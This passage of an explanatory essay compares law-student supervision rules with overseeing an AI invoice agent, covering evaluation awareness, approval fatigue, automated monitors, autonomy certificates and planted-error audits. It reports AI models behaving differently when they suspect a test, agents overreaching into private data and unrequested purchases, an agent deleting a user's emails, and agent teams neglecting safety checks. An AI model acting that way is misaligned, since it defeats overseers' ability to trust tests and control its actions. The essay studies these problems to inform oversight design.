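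These scores probably overstate what a model would notice unprompted, since the questions raise the possibility of a test. Li and colleagues also did not measure whether models act on what they recognise, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), AI models controlled simulated robots, sometimes under hazardous instructions. All three open-weight models behaved unsafely less often when their visible reasoning included a suspicion that they were in a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely 24% of the time with the suspicion and 39% without it. Yet suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, but still poured the liquid.

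Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of whether that awareness affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. In one, researchers inserted or removed reasoning about being evaluated, and the rate of covert actions changed. In another, researchers adjusted test awareness inside the models, and the size and direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour varied between models. An operator therefore cannot correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount.

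Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion will not settle whether it knew it was being tested either. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model voiced awareness of a test in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. It may have recognised the test in some of the other 91% without mentioning it.

The invoice company can at least make its tests look like ordinary work. It should use real past invoices and the instructions it plans to give the agent in service, and avoid obviously fake supplier names such as "Test Company Ltd". But good conduct in these tests is not a strong reason to give the agent the payment tool. If the agent starts at level 1, the company can learn from real work while the software blocks the most harmful acts.

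### High averages and unreliable work

Ability is easier to test than conduct, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it but won't get any better at reading a blurred total. However, the usual score is an average over single attempts, which can be excellent even when the agent repeatedly fails at particular kinds of work.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then used the six answers to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models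 averaged 85.8% on this measure.

Small differences between models on the usual single-try score became large when a model had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall on the second measure came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right on some tries only. An operator needs a wide range of test invoices to find the cases an agent always gets wrong, and repeated runs to find those it sometimes gets wrong.

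Several of the results matter to a company that receives scanned invoices. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills, though people found it easy. In about 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An invoice total with one wrong digit would look normal in a list of payments.

The questions don't show the invoice agent's actual error rate, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed and gave the models no tools. People also made mistakes. Without tools and with one attempt at each question, they correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group. The company should therefore measure its clerks' mistakes on the same invoices before deciding that the agent is worse.

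If the invoice agent handles 99% of invoices correctly, it will get about four of the day's 400 wrong. If mistakes are independent, it will have a faultless day less than 2% of the time. At 99.9%, about two days in three would be faultless. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 invoices without a mistake, so 300 clean results show with about 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1%. Showing with similar confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean results.

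### Certificates for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body issue autonomy certificates for agents. A developer would give the body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent acts at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, non-profit organisations or companies could issue certificates, and name the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR as examples.

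Such a certificate would cap an agent's autonomy without showing that the agent was safe. To find the right autonomy level, Feng and colleagues suggest first running the agent without help. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a tester increases the help until the agent reaches it. The certificate then reflects the least help the agent needed. Under this method, an invoice agent that finished every task alone could receive the highest level even if it had also read the payroll folder. This is a real risk because Zhang and colleagues found that completion and overreach were uncorrelated, so the test should count any overreach as a failure.

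The certificate would apply to one configuration in one working environment. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains a tool for changing a database, which creates new situations where it should ask for approval. A certificate that named only the model would also leave out settings that can affect its performance. When Kelly and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its low reasoning setting instead of its highest, its score for consistent answers fell from 67.6% to 35.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's score barely changed.

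A request for one AI model may be sent to another. Kelly and colleagues meant to test Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by the time they ran their tests, requests for it were going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company could likewise end up with a different model reading its invoices without changing its settings. The certificate should therefore record the exact version, and the company should check which version is handling its requests.

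This also limits how much an outside body can certify. Suppose a software firm sells the invoice agent with a certificate based on tests in the firm's own demonstration accounts. If the buyer then connects the agent to different accounting software and adds two pages of instructions, the certificate no longer covers the agent in use. Either the independent body must retest it at the buyer's premises, which would be expensive for a small company, or the buyer must do the final check. Student practice divides the work similarly, with the dean vouching for a student's general training and the supervising attorney for the student's readiness in a particular court. At the invoice company, internal audit would do the final check.

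### What clients and courts learn about a student

Before acting for an individual client in Massachusetts, even a certified student must disclose that they are a law student and get the client to sign a document that acknowledges this and authorises the student to act in a named matter. The supervising attorney also signs to accept the role.

The court gets its own written notice at the student's first appearance in each case. The notice gives the supervising attorney's name and registration number and the expected end date of the placement, and both the student and the attorney sign it to confirm that the student is eligible. At every later appearance, the student announces their name, certification and supervisor's name on the record. Students who appear for the state can sometimes skip the written notice but must still make the announcement.

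In California, law students doing supervised work may call themselves only "Certified Law Student", and any written material must carry that title and the supervising attorney's name. Clients could previously approve appearances by certified students in general, but under the new rule they consent to an appearance by a particular student. An agent's operator faces a similar choice between asking people to accept "AI" in general and asking them to accept a specific agent for a specific job.

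A California student needs the tribunal's approval to appear. Massachusetts judges can also limit appearances, but they should normally allow a student who is prepared and competent to appear.

Chadwick worries that the gaps in many states' consent rules weaken the client's choice. Clients can easily mistake a student for a lawyer, and a student who never has to ask for consent may conclude that the client's wishes don't matter. Chadwick responds to the objection that more forms would be a burden by pointing out that lawyers already use written agreements for their services. That answers the complaint about paperwork, but a signature is still weak evidence of free choice when the client's only alternative is to have no lawyer.

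### Duties to disclose AI

The European Union now has a general duty of disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, as Tridwip reports in *EU introduces world's first AI law* (2026). Providers of systems that generate text, images, video or audio must also add marks that software can detect. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcement the same day. Penalties under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems are on hold, according to Fadilpašić's *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026).

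If the invoice agent wrote to a supplier in France and answered the replies, the duty to disclose under Article 50 would probably apply. It is less likely to apply when the agent reads that supplier's invoice and prepares the payment, because nobody at the supplier deals directly with the agent. Yet a misread invoice could harm the supplier more than an unlabelled email. Article 50 also gives people much less than a student's client gets in Massachusetts. They learn they are dealing with AI, but they don't get a named supervisor or a form they can refuse to sign.

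American states have written narrower disclosure duties. California's bot law, which took effect in 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Utah's 2024 law, as first enacted, required many businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asked, and members of licensed occupations to disclose it without being asked. Neither law was designed for a supplier whose customer uses software to process invoices.

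A label such as "AI agent" also doesn't identify the particular agent or who runs it. Under proposals for agent identifiers, an agent's messages would carry a code or record that the recipient could look up. Feng and colleagues would store the autonomy certificate with the agent's other data, where developers and other agents could read it. Werbach's proposed register of agents could serve a similar purpose. The Massachusetts notice includes the supervising attorney's number, which the court can look up, and an agent's identifier should likewise lead to a responsible person. The recipient also needs a way to verify the identifier, because a fraudster can copy a code into a false email as easily as a company logo.

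### People who never agreed

The invoice company can get its own staff to agree to the agent. Getting its suppliers' consent is harder, because there may be hundreds of them and many depend on the company's orders. A small supplier will probably sign a consent form from its largest customer whatever it thinks of the agent, so the company would learn little from a signature and even less from no reply.

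A supplier is more like the opposing party in a student's case than like the student's client. The opposing party can also suffer from the student's mistakes, and nobody asks for its consent. Its protection comes from knowing who the student and supervisor are, and from a judge who can step in. A supplier has no judge, so the company has to provide some of that protection. It can tell suppliers about the agent before the agent starts work, give them a person to contact, and let them have a clerk handle their invoices without giving a reason. If one supplier in twenty chose a clerk, and those suppliers sent average numbers of invoices, the clerks would take back 20 invoices a day.

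But the company should not rely on suppliers to report mistakes. A supplier will usually complain about a missing payment but may say nothing about an overpayment. For people who never chose the agent, limits on what it can do matter more than being told about it.

### The invoice agent's certificate and notice

The certificate below covers only the agent's first job. All the details are invented.

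| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, configuration 1 |
| Model | Exact version recorded; high reasoning setting |
| Instructions and software | Versions of 2 November 2026 |
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox; look up orders and suppliers; write draft entries and payments |
| Workplace | Accounts payable department only |
| Permitted work | Level 1: the agent reads and drafts, and clerks make every payment |
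| Excluded work | Scanned and photographed invoices, which go to a clerk |
| Ability test | 300 past invoices, each in four versions, with four runs of each version |
| Result | 4,752 of 4,800 runs correct (99.0%); 279 of 300 invoices correct in all 16 runs (93.0%) |
| Conduct test | 200 tasks with a forbidden shortcut; the agent tried it in nine, and the software blocked all nine |
| Known weakness | The model may have recognised the tests |
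| Agent supervisor | D. Pritchard, who has accepted the role in writing |
| Issued by | Internal audit, 30 November 2026 |
| Ends | 26 February 2027, or on any change to the configuration |

The four versions of each invoice differ in small ways, such as the layout or the order of the items, as the questions do in *Humanity's First Exam*. Of the 21 invoices that the agent sometimes got wrong, 15 were scans, so audit excluded scans. The 99.0% average alone would not have revealed the problem with scans. The agent has no payment tool at level 1, but the nine attempted shortcuts would be a good reason to refuse it one.

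The company sends this notice to every supplier a week before the agent starts:

> From 7 December, an AI agent will read the invoices you send us and prepare them for payment. Our clerks will check its work and make every payment. The agent cannot change your bank details, and we will never ask for them in reply to this message. D. Pritchard supervises the agent. If a payment is late or wrong, or if you want a clerk to handle your invoices instead, you can call the accounts number on your purchase order. A person will reply within one working day.

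The permission table has no entry for sending email, so a clerk also checks and sends any query the agent drafts for a supplier. The company adds a line at the bottom of the email, "Drafted by our AI agent; supervisor D. Pritchard", for the same reason a California student's letter carries the lawyer's name.

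## Supervising the work

D. Pritchard has agreed in writing to supervise the invoice agent. Under student practice rules, a lawyer who signs the equivalent form takes on specific duties. The rules make clear who must supervise, but they do much less to ensure that the supervisor pays attention. People who supervise AI agents also have trouble paying attention, and researchers have begun to measure how much they miss.

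### What a supervising attorney must do

The Supreme Court of California's rule requires the supervising attorney to train and counsel the student to do the permitted work competently. The attorney must also approve the student's advice and negotiation plans, sign documents, and attend depositions and most hearings, though a government agency may send a designated staff lawyer to attend instead.

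California also restricts who can supervise students. Since June, a supervising attorney must have practised law for at least four years in the United States and have spent the two years just before the placement practising in California or teaching at a California law school. Previously, two years of practice or teaching were enough.

One attorney may supervise at most five students at a time, or 25 if supervising students in a law school or government training programme is the attorney's full-time job. A full-time supervisor with 25 students has an average of 96 minutes for each in a 40-hour week, and every hour spent in court with one student leaves less time for the others.

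A student may act only while an approved attorney is supervising, so a student whose supervisor leaves the firm must stop or find another supervisor. An AI agent keeps running when its supervisor goes on holiday, so the invoice company should have the payment tool refuse every payment on days when neither Pritchard nor a named deputy is on duty.

An attorney in the room can also take over. Chadwick, who directs a law school clinic, warns that a hearing can go wrong quickly even for a well-prepared student, and that the supervisor may then have to step in to protect the client. Such moments may be rare, but a supervisor who stayed at the office also cannot give the student specific feedback. A judge's corrections do not replace that feedback, because a judge's job is different from an advocate's.

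Pritchard also needs a way to take over from the agent. This requires a control that stops payments at once, from a phone as well as a desk, and a list of the invoices the agent has finished, so that a clerk can carry on from there. Summer Yue had no such control on her phone when her agent began deleting her emails.

Training is harder to copy. When a lawyer corrects a student, the student improves and the certification stays valid. To make a lasting correction to the agent, Pritchard must have someone change its instructions or tools, which ends the certificate internal audit issued. The company could release minor corrections in monthly batches and retest the agent once per batch. A correction that prevents a serious mistake should not wait, so the clerks would have to go back to handling the affected invoices themselves until the retest.

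### Supervision in name only

California's student practice rule caps the number of students one lawyer may supervise, but it sets no minimum supervision time for any student. The same court order sets a minimum for a different programme, in which people study law under a lawyer or judge instead of attending law school. Supervisors in that programme must give at least 20 hours of direct supervision a month, set a graded examination every month, record the hours for a report to the State Bar, and take no more than two students. These heavier duties make sense because the supervisor is replacing a whole law school, but they also show that a court can require a minimum amount of supervision and evidence that it took place.

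Chadwick objects that many states let students practise outside any law school programme, under lawyers who need no training as supervisors and whose supervision nobody checks. In Kansas, students can handle lists of minor prosecutions without a supervisor in court. Chadwick argues that good supervision takes so much time that a lawyer who accepts a student on these terms either has an unusual amount of time to spare or is not supervising properly.

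Chadwick would tie all student practice to a law school, with a faculty member either supervising the student or overseeing the outside lawyer who does. For states that reject this requirement, Chadwick recommends requiring supervisors to attend court, capping the number of students, and holding supervisors responsible for ethical violations that result from poor training or supervision.

Chadwick bases the argument on the text of the rules and on lawyers' incentives. Chadwick does not measure how many hours outside lawyers spend with their students, and accepts that some are devoted mentors. But many states' rules provide no way to distinguish them from lawyers who want cheap labour.

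People who favour wider student practice mostly answer that it helps clients who would otherwise have no lawyer. In Kansas, a group including the dean of the University of Kansas law school asked the state's highest court to stop limiting students to poor clients, partly because the limit would be hard to administer in rural areas. Rural residents who can afford a lawyer may still be unable to find one. Chadwick replies that there is no evidence that states with such a limit have trouble administering it, and that the District of Columbia solves the rural problem by letting students represent anyone unlikely to get a lawyer because of limited means or the nature of the claim. The former student practitioner's account for the Boston Bar Association is a more personal defence.

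None of these replies shows that absent supervisors were doing their job, but they do point to a real problem with requiring more supervision. Every extra hour a rule requires of supervisors will probably reduce the number of lawyers who volunteer, and some clients will then have no one to represent them.

### How clients fare

Results for clients would best settle the argument, but there is little good evidence on them. The best-known experiment is Greiner and Pattanayak's *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012). They worked with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students supervised by practising attorneys represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. Among people who had asked the Bureau for help with an appeal over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts, a random draw decided who was offered representation.

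Of the 207 claimants, 78 received an offer, and 76% of them won, compared with 72% of the other 129. With groups this small, the true effect of an offer could plausibly range from about 8 percentage points worse to 16 points better, so the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit. The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks, which matters to someone without wages.

The trial measured the effect of being offered a representative, not of having one. Many claimants who received no offer found representation elsewhere, which shrinks the difference between the groups. People who contact a legal aid office may also be better than most at presenting their own case. And 72% of claimants without an offer won, which left limited room for improvement.

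More importantly for student practice, Greiner and Pattanayak did not compare students with licensed lawyers or one kind of supervision with another. Their result is therefore no evidence either way on whether supervision makes a student's work as good as a lawyer's. A trial of supervision would need to put the attorney in the room for randomly chosen hearings and on the telephone for the rest. Courts would find that hard to arrange, but an operator could run an equivalent trial on invoices within weeks. Researchers have already run related experiments on people who supervise agents.

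### How often people approve

Much of the data comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concerns Claude Code, its programming agent. For a long time, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

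Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request on screen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline is usually called approval fatigue.

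An automated check, in which another model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only six that it had let through, so using both reviews would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose. An accountant releasing an employer's money would probably check more carefully. But low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

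Staff who get too many approval requests may also widen the agent's permissions themselves by turning the requests off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Pritchard should not be able to switch off approvals for payments, however tedious they become.

The same users who refused 3% of single requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan gives a person more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that users paid more attention to plans. It is still consistent with California's choice to have the attorney approve a negotiating plan before the talks. For the invoice agent, the closest equivalent is a list of the day's proposed payments, with totals for each supplier and anything unusual at the top. A reviewer would notice a duplicated £4,800 invoice more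 easily in that list than in two requests three hours apart.

Software workers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115. How closely these workers checked an agent depended partly on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a system should not treat it as a lasting preference. They also recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If Pritchard rejects a payment because the agent matched it to the wrong order, the agent needs to know whether to find the right order or leave the invoice to a clerk.

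### Rules written in advance

If people tire of deciding case by case, they could decide once instead. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The study, including questionnaires, took about 11 minutes on average. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass.

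One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time per person |
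|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated check first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action and 14.5 points less than the automated check, though the second difference was not significant under a stricter statistical test. The rules also did not reliably save time. Participants felt in control under all three designs, so an operator would learn little about how well a design blocks overreach by asking supervisors whether they felt in control.

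Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for them to make during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Before the day began, Yan had asked participants what the agent should never do, and 17 of the 35 later approved at least one action they had ruled out.

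The experiment does not explain why people with standing rules approved more of what they saw. Perhaps they felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the danger. Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, although the gap was slightly larger among those originally assigned at random. Some of the overreach was mild. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm a flight approved it, and they were not clearly wrong.

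Even with those limits, the first group's result should worry an operator that relies on approvals, because people who reviewed every action still let through about two-fifths of the overreach. The invoice company's permission table is a set of standing rules, and its "approval" entries correspond to Yan's "ask". Changing a supplier's bank details is marked "blocked", and it should stay blocked however sensible the agent's reason sounds.

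### Experience and knowledge of the work

California's four-year requirement is based on the assumption that experienced people supervise better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

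Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption figures do not show how much these users catch, because they do not count the harmful actions that nobody interrupted. In about a third of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Humans were also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

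Watching an agent and interrupting it suits programming, where a person can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It also suits the invoice agent's reading and drafting, but not its payments, because by the time Pritchard notices a wrong payment, the money has left.

The kind of experience also matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate how well each user understood the task. The session record confirmed success, for example with a passing test, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of other users. In sessions that produced code, people in other large occupations did nearly as well as software professionals.

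These ratings come from a model reading transcripts, and people who know a subject may differ from novices in other ways. But the pattern suggests that Pritchard needs to know accounts payable better than programming. Anthropic's own example of an expert is an accountant who has never used a programming language but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a program must follow. An invoice company that copied California's rule might ask for four years' experience in an accounts department. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so the company would have less reason to require twenty years.

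### When several agents share the job

A company might divide the invoice work among several agents, with one reading invoices, another matching them to orders, and a third preparing payments. Each could do its part correctly without any of them checking whether the company owed the money.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that kind of failure in software projects. In one project, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Sometimes a single agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

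Teams of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote programs with a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of programs the model wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem when they noticed it. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

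Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, helped on most models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked best.

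Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The same combination again worked best on a second project, a program that recommended news articles. But shirked responsibility explained less of the gap there, and for Mythos Preview the gap was only 3 points. The safety lead was also an AI agent, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about naming a human.

It does suggest that whoever is named as responsible needs a duty to check the whole product and the power to change it. A lead with both usually made a difference, while making every agent responsible changed little. Chadwick's absent supervisors have the title but don't do the checking. At the invoice company, one agent should be responsible for checking each payment from invoice to order to delivery, with the power to hold it. Pritchard should have the same power over the whole operation, including the right to refuse more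 invoices than one person can review.

### Four ways to review 400 invoices

Suppose the agent has its payment tool and Pritchard must review its work. Spending one minute on each of the 400 invoices takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes of a seven-hour working day for calls, queries and everything else. Pritchard would pass the fiftieth approval within the first hour. After that point, Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty. Pritchard would probably speed up. At five seconds each, the whole queue takes 33 minutes, and the record would still show 400 approvals by a named supervisor.

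The company has four basic ways to use Pritchard's time. Each can fail in a different way, and each failure leaves signs that internal audit can look for.

| Method | Pritchard's time each day | Failure it invites | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 6 hours 40 minutes | Pritchard approves out of habit | Approvals take seconds; planted errors get through |
| Random sample of 40 small payments | 40 minutes | Errors at one supplier go unseen for days | Suppliers report mistakes before the sample finds them |
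| Review by consequence, covering the 60 larger or unusual invoices | 1 hour | Mistakes and fraud stay below the limit | Payments bunch just under £1,000 |
| Automated review | Only the payments it holds | The reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent | The random sample finds errors that the reviewer passed |

Full review is still useful when the queue is short. At level 2 the agent needs approval for every payment, so the company could give it only 60 invoices a day and leave the other 340 with the clerks. California caps the number of students each lawyer may supervise, but for agents it is more useful to cap the number of decisions each reviewer handles, because one agent can produce more work than many students. Pritchard could review the 60 invoices in two sittings, although Anthropic's figures do not show whether a break restores attention.

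Sampling helps estimate how often the agent is wrong, but it can't be relied on to stop any particular error. Suppose 340 small payments go out each day and Pritchard checks 40 of them afterwards. If the agent keeps misreading invoices from a supplier that sends two a day, the sample has about a 22% chance of catching at least one on a given day and about a 71% chance over a working week. By Friday the company could have made ten wrong payments. Software should choose the sample, because Pritchard would be tempted to pick easy invoices, and the selection should be hidden from the agent.

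Review by consequence focuses supervisors' time where a mistake would do the most harm, just as courts require a lawyer to be present in serious cases. But a fraudster who learns that nobody reads invoices under £1,000 will send one for £960. The weekly limit for each supplier helps only if the fraudster uses one supplier's name, so supervisors also need to check a random sample of small payments.

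Automated review does not get tired, and Anthropic's testers make a strong case for it, but it also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, its automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

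The poor results for review in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams do not count against all automated checks, because those reviewers had a broad brief to judge a colleague's work. Anthropic's check assesses only whether one action is dangerous and authorised, and it does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot sway its decision. An automated invoice reviewer should be similarly narrow. It could compare the supplier, amount and order number on the original invoice with the proposed payment, without access to the first agent's conclusions. Using a different developer's model for the review might reduce the mistakes that both models make, though both could still misread a badly printed total.

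The methods work better together than alone. At level 3, the automated reviewer could check all 400 payments before they went out, while Pritchard approved the 60 larger or unusual ones and sampled 40 of the rest. This would take her 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, plus time to review any payments the automated reviewer held. In Anthropic's tests on its own staff's programming work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would hold fewer than two good payments a day, but nobody knows whether the rate would be the same for invoices.

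### Testing the reviewer

If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, Pritchard's 60 approvals will contain about three errors a week. If Pritchard finds none one week, you can't tell from the approval record whether the agent did well or Pritchard stopped looking.

Internal audit can tell them apart by planting errors. It could add two false invoices a day to Pritchard's queue, such as one with a wrong digit in the total, a duplicate under a new number, or a bill for goods that never arrived. The payment tool must block these invoices even if Pritchard approves them, just as no dangerous command ran in Anthropic's study. Pritchard should know that audit plants errors, but not when or what kind.

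Over four weeks, Pritchard would see 40 planted errors. Catching 36 would be a rate of 90%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. Audit should also look at which errors Pritchard missed. If most were late in the queue, the queue is too long. If Pritchard keeps missing duplicates, the company should have software search for them, since it does this better than people do.

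People can learn to recognise tests, as models do. If every planted invoice comes from an unfamiliar supplier, Pritchard will soon check those suppliers closely and approve the others with little scrutiny. Audit can reduce this problem by altering copies of real invoices and reusing mistakes the agent has made. The automated reviewer needs to be tested the same way, and audit can run thousands of altered invoices through it overnight.

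California checks how long a supervising attorney has practised, but it doesn't test whether the attorney would notice a student's mistake. Planting errors in a real client's case to find out would be hard to defend. A company can plant errors among the invoices its AI agent handles, and so learn whether the supervisor is paying attention before a real mistake affects a supplier.

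## Deciding when to widen the agent's authority

The invoice company has a growing record of approvals, corrections and planted errors, which shows how its agent works and how well Pritchard checks it. The company will want to use that record to decide when the agent can do more alone. A law student in Massachusetts also gains authority in stages, but does not advance on the basis of good work in court.

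### Credits and an exam

Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's rule, a student starts under direct supervision and can move to general supervision in the lower courts after completing two-thirds of the degree. Certification normally ends at graduation, but a graduate can continue in the same placement by notifying the court's clerk and applying in time for the first bar exam after graduation. The certification then lasts until admission to the bar or six months after the exam, whichever comes first, but a graduate who misses or fails the exam loses it and must tell the clerk within seven days.

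Students don't gain authority by doing good work or appearing at more hearings. Those with the same credits reach general supervision on the same day, whether they have argued forty motions or none. A graduate who has served clients well for two years still loses the right to appear by failing the exam. Bad work, however, can hold a student back, since a judge can turn away someone who is unprepared and a cautious attorney can keep attending hearings.

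Credits and exams are more practical than a work record because a clerk can check them in minutes and a supervising attorney who wants to spend less time supervising can't inflate them. But neither measures how well someone does the job. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Practice-Ready Licensing* (2024) argues that American bar exams fall short of their purpose of protecting the public from incompetent lawyers.

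California required even people who had practised for years to pass the bar exam. *Rule 9.49. Provisional Licensure of 2020 Law School Graduates* (California Rules of Court, 2025) let graduates affected by the pandemic do most kinds of legal work under a supervising lawyer. That work gave them no right to a full licence, and the programme ended on 31 December 2025 for those who had still not passed. The rule also barred them from touching client trust accounts, where lawyers hold clients' money, however well they performed. Similarly, the invoice agent can never earn the right to change bank details.

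An agent has no equivalent of credits, because an agent whose model and instructions are fixed is no better in its sixth month than in its first. Time in service is useful only for the evidence people collect during it. The bar exam has a closer counterpart, because an operator can require a test written and graded by people who gain nothing if the agent passes.

### Licences based on supervised work

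In two states, supervised work does count towards a licence. New Hampshire's Daniel Webster Scholar programme starts in the second year of law school. Students spend two years on a set curriculum of practical exercises and placements, and reviewers then decide whether to admit them to the bar based on their performance over the whole period. A speaker involved in the programme described it to New Hampshire Public Radio as "a two-year bar exam instead of a two-day bar exam". Graduates who want to practise in another state may still have to take the ordinary bar exam.

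The research institute IAALS worked with an evaluation firm to find out whether the programme prepared lawyers better. In simulated client interviews, its students outscored lawyers who had joined the bar within the previous two years. The result is encouraging, but the programme selects its students, so some of the difference may have existed before they started, and interviewing clients is a small part of a lawyer's work.

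Oregon's Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination, which opened to law graduates in 2024, relies more directly on real work. A graduate with a provisional licence works for a supervising attorney and submits a portfolio to the state's bar examiners. According to the Oregon State Bar, the portfolio must include eight pieces of written work, two client interviews or similar meetings, and two negotiations. The graduate must also complete 675 hours of work, or about 17 weeks at full time. Employers must normally pay the graduate at least what they pay other recent law graduates, which removes much of the incentive to use the scheme for cheap labour.

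Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026) reports that every participant so far has worked more than the required hours while finishing the portfolio, so the portfolio has been the harder requirement to meet. In the first year, nobody obtained a licence in less than seven months, and the average was eleven.

The route is still small. Oregon State Bar's *Justice for the People* counts 49 lawyers admitted through it in 2025, about 7% of the year's new lawyers. Another 311 were admitted through the bar exam, and 304 already had a licence elsewhere. The state had 211 registered supervising attorneys and 182 approved employers.

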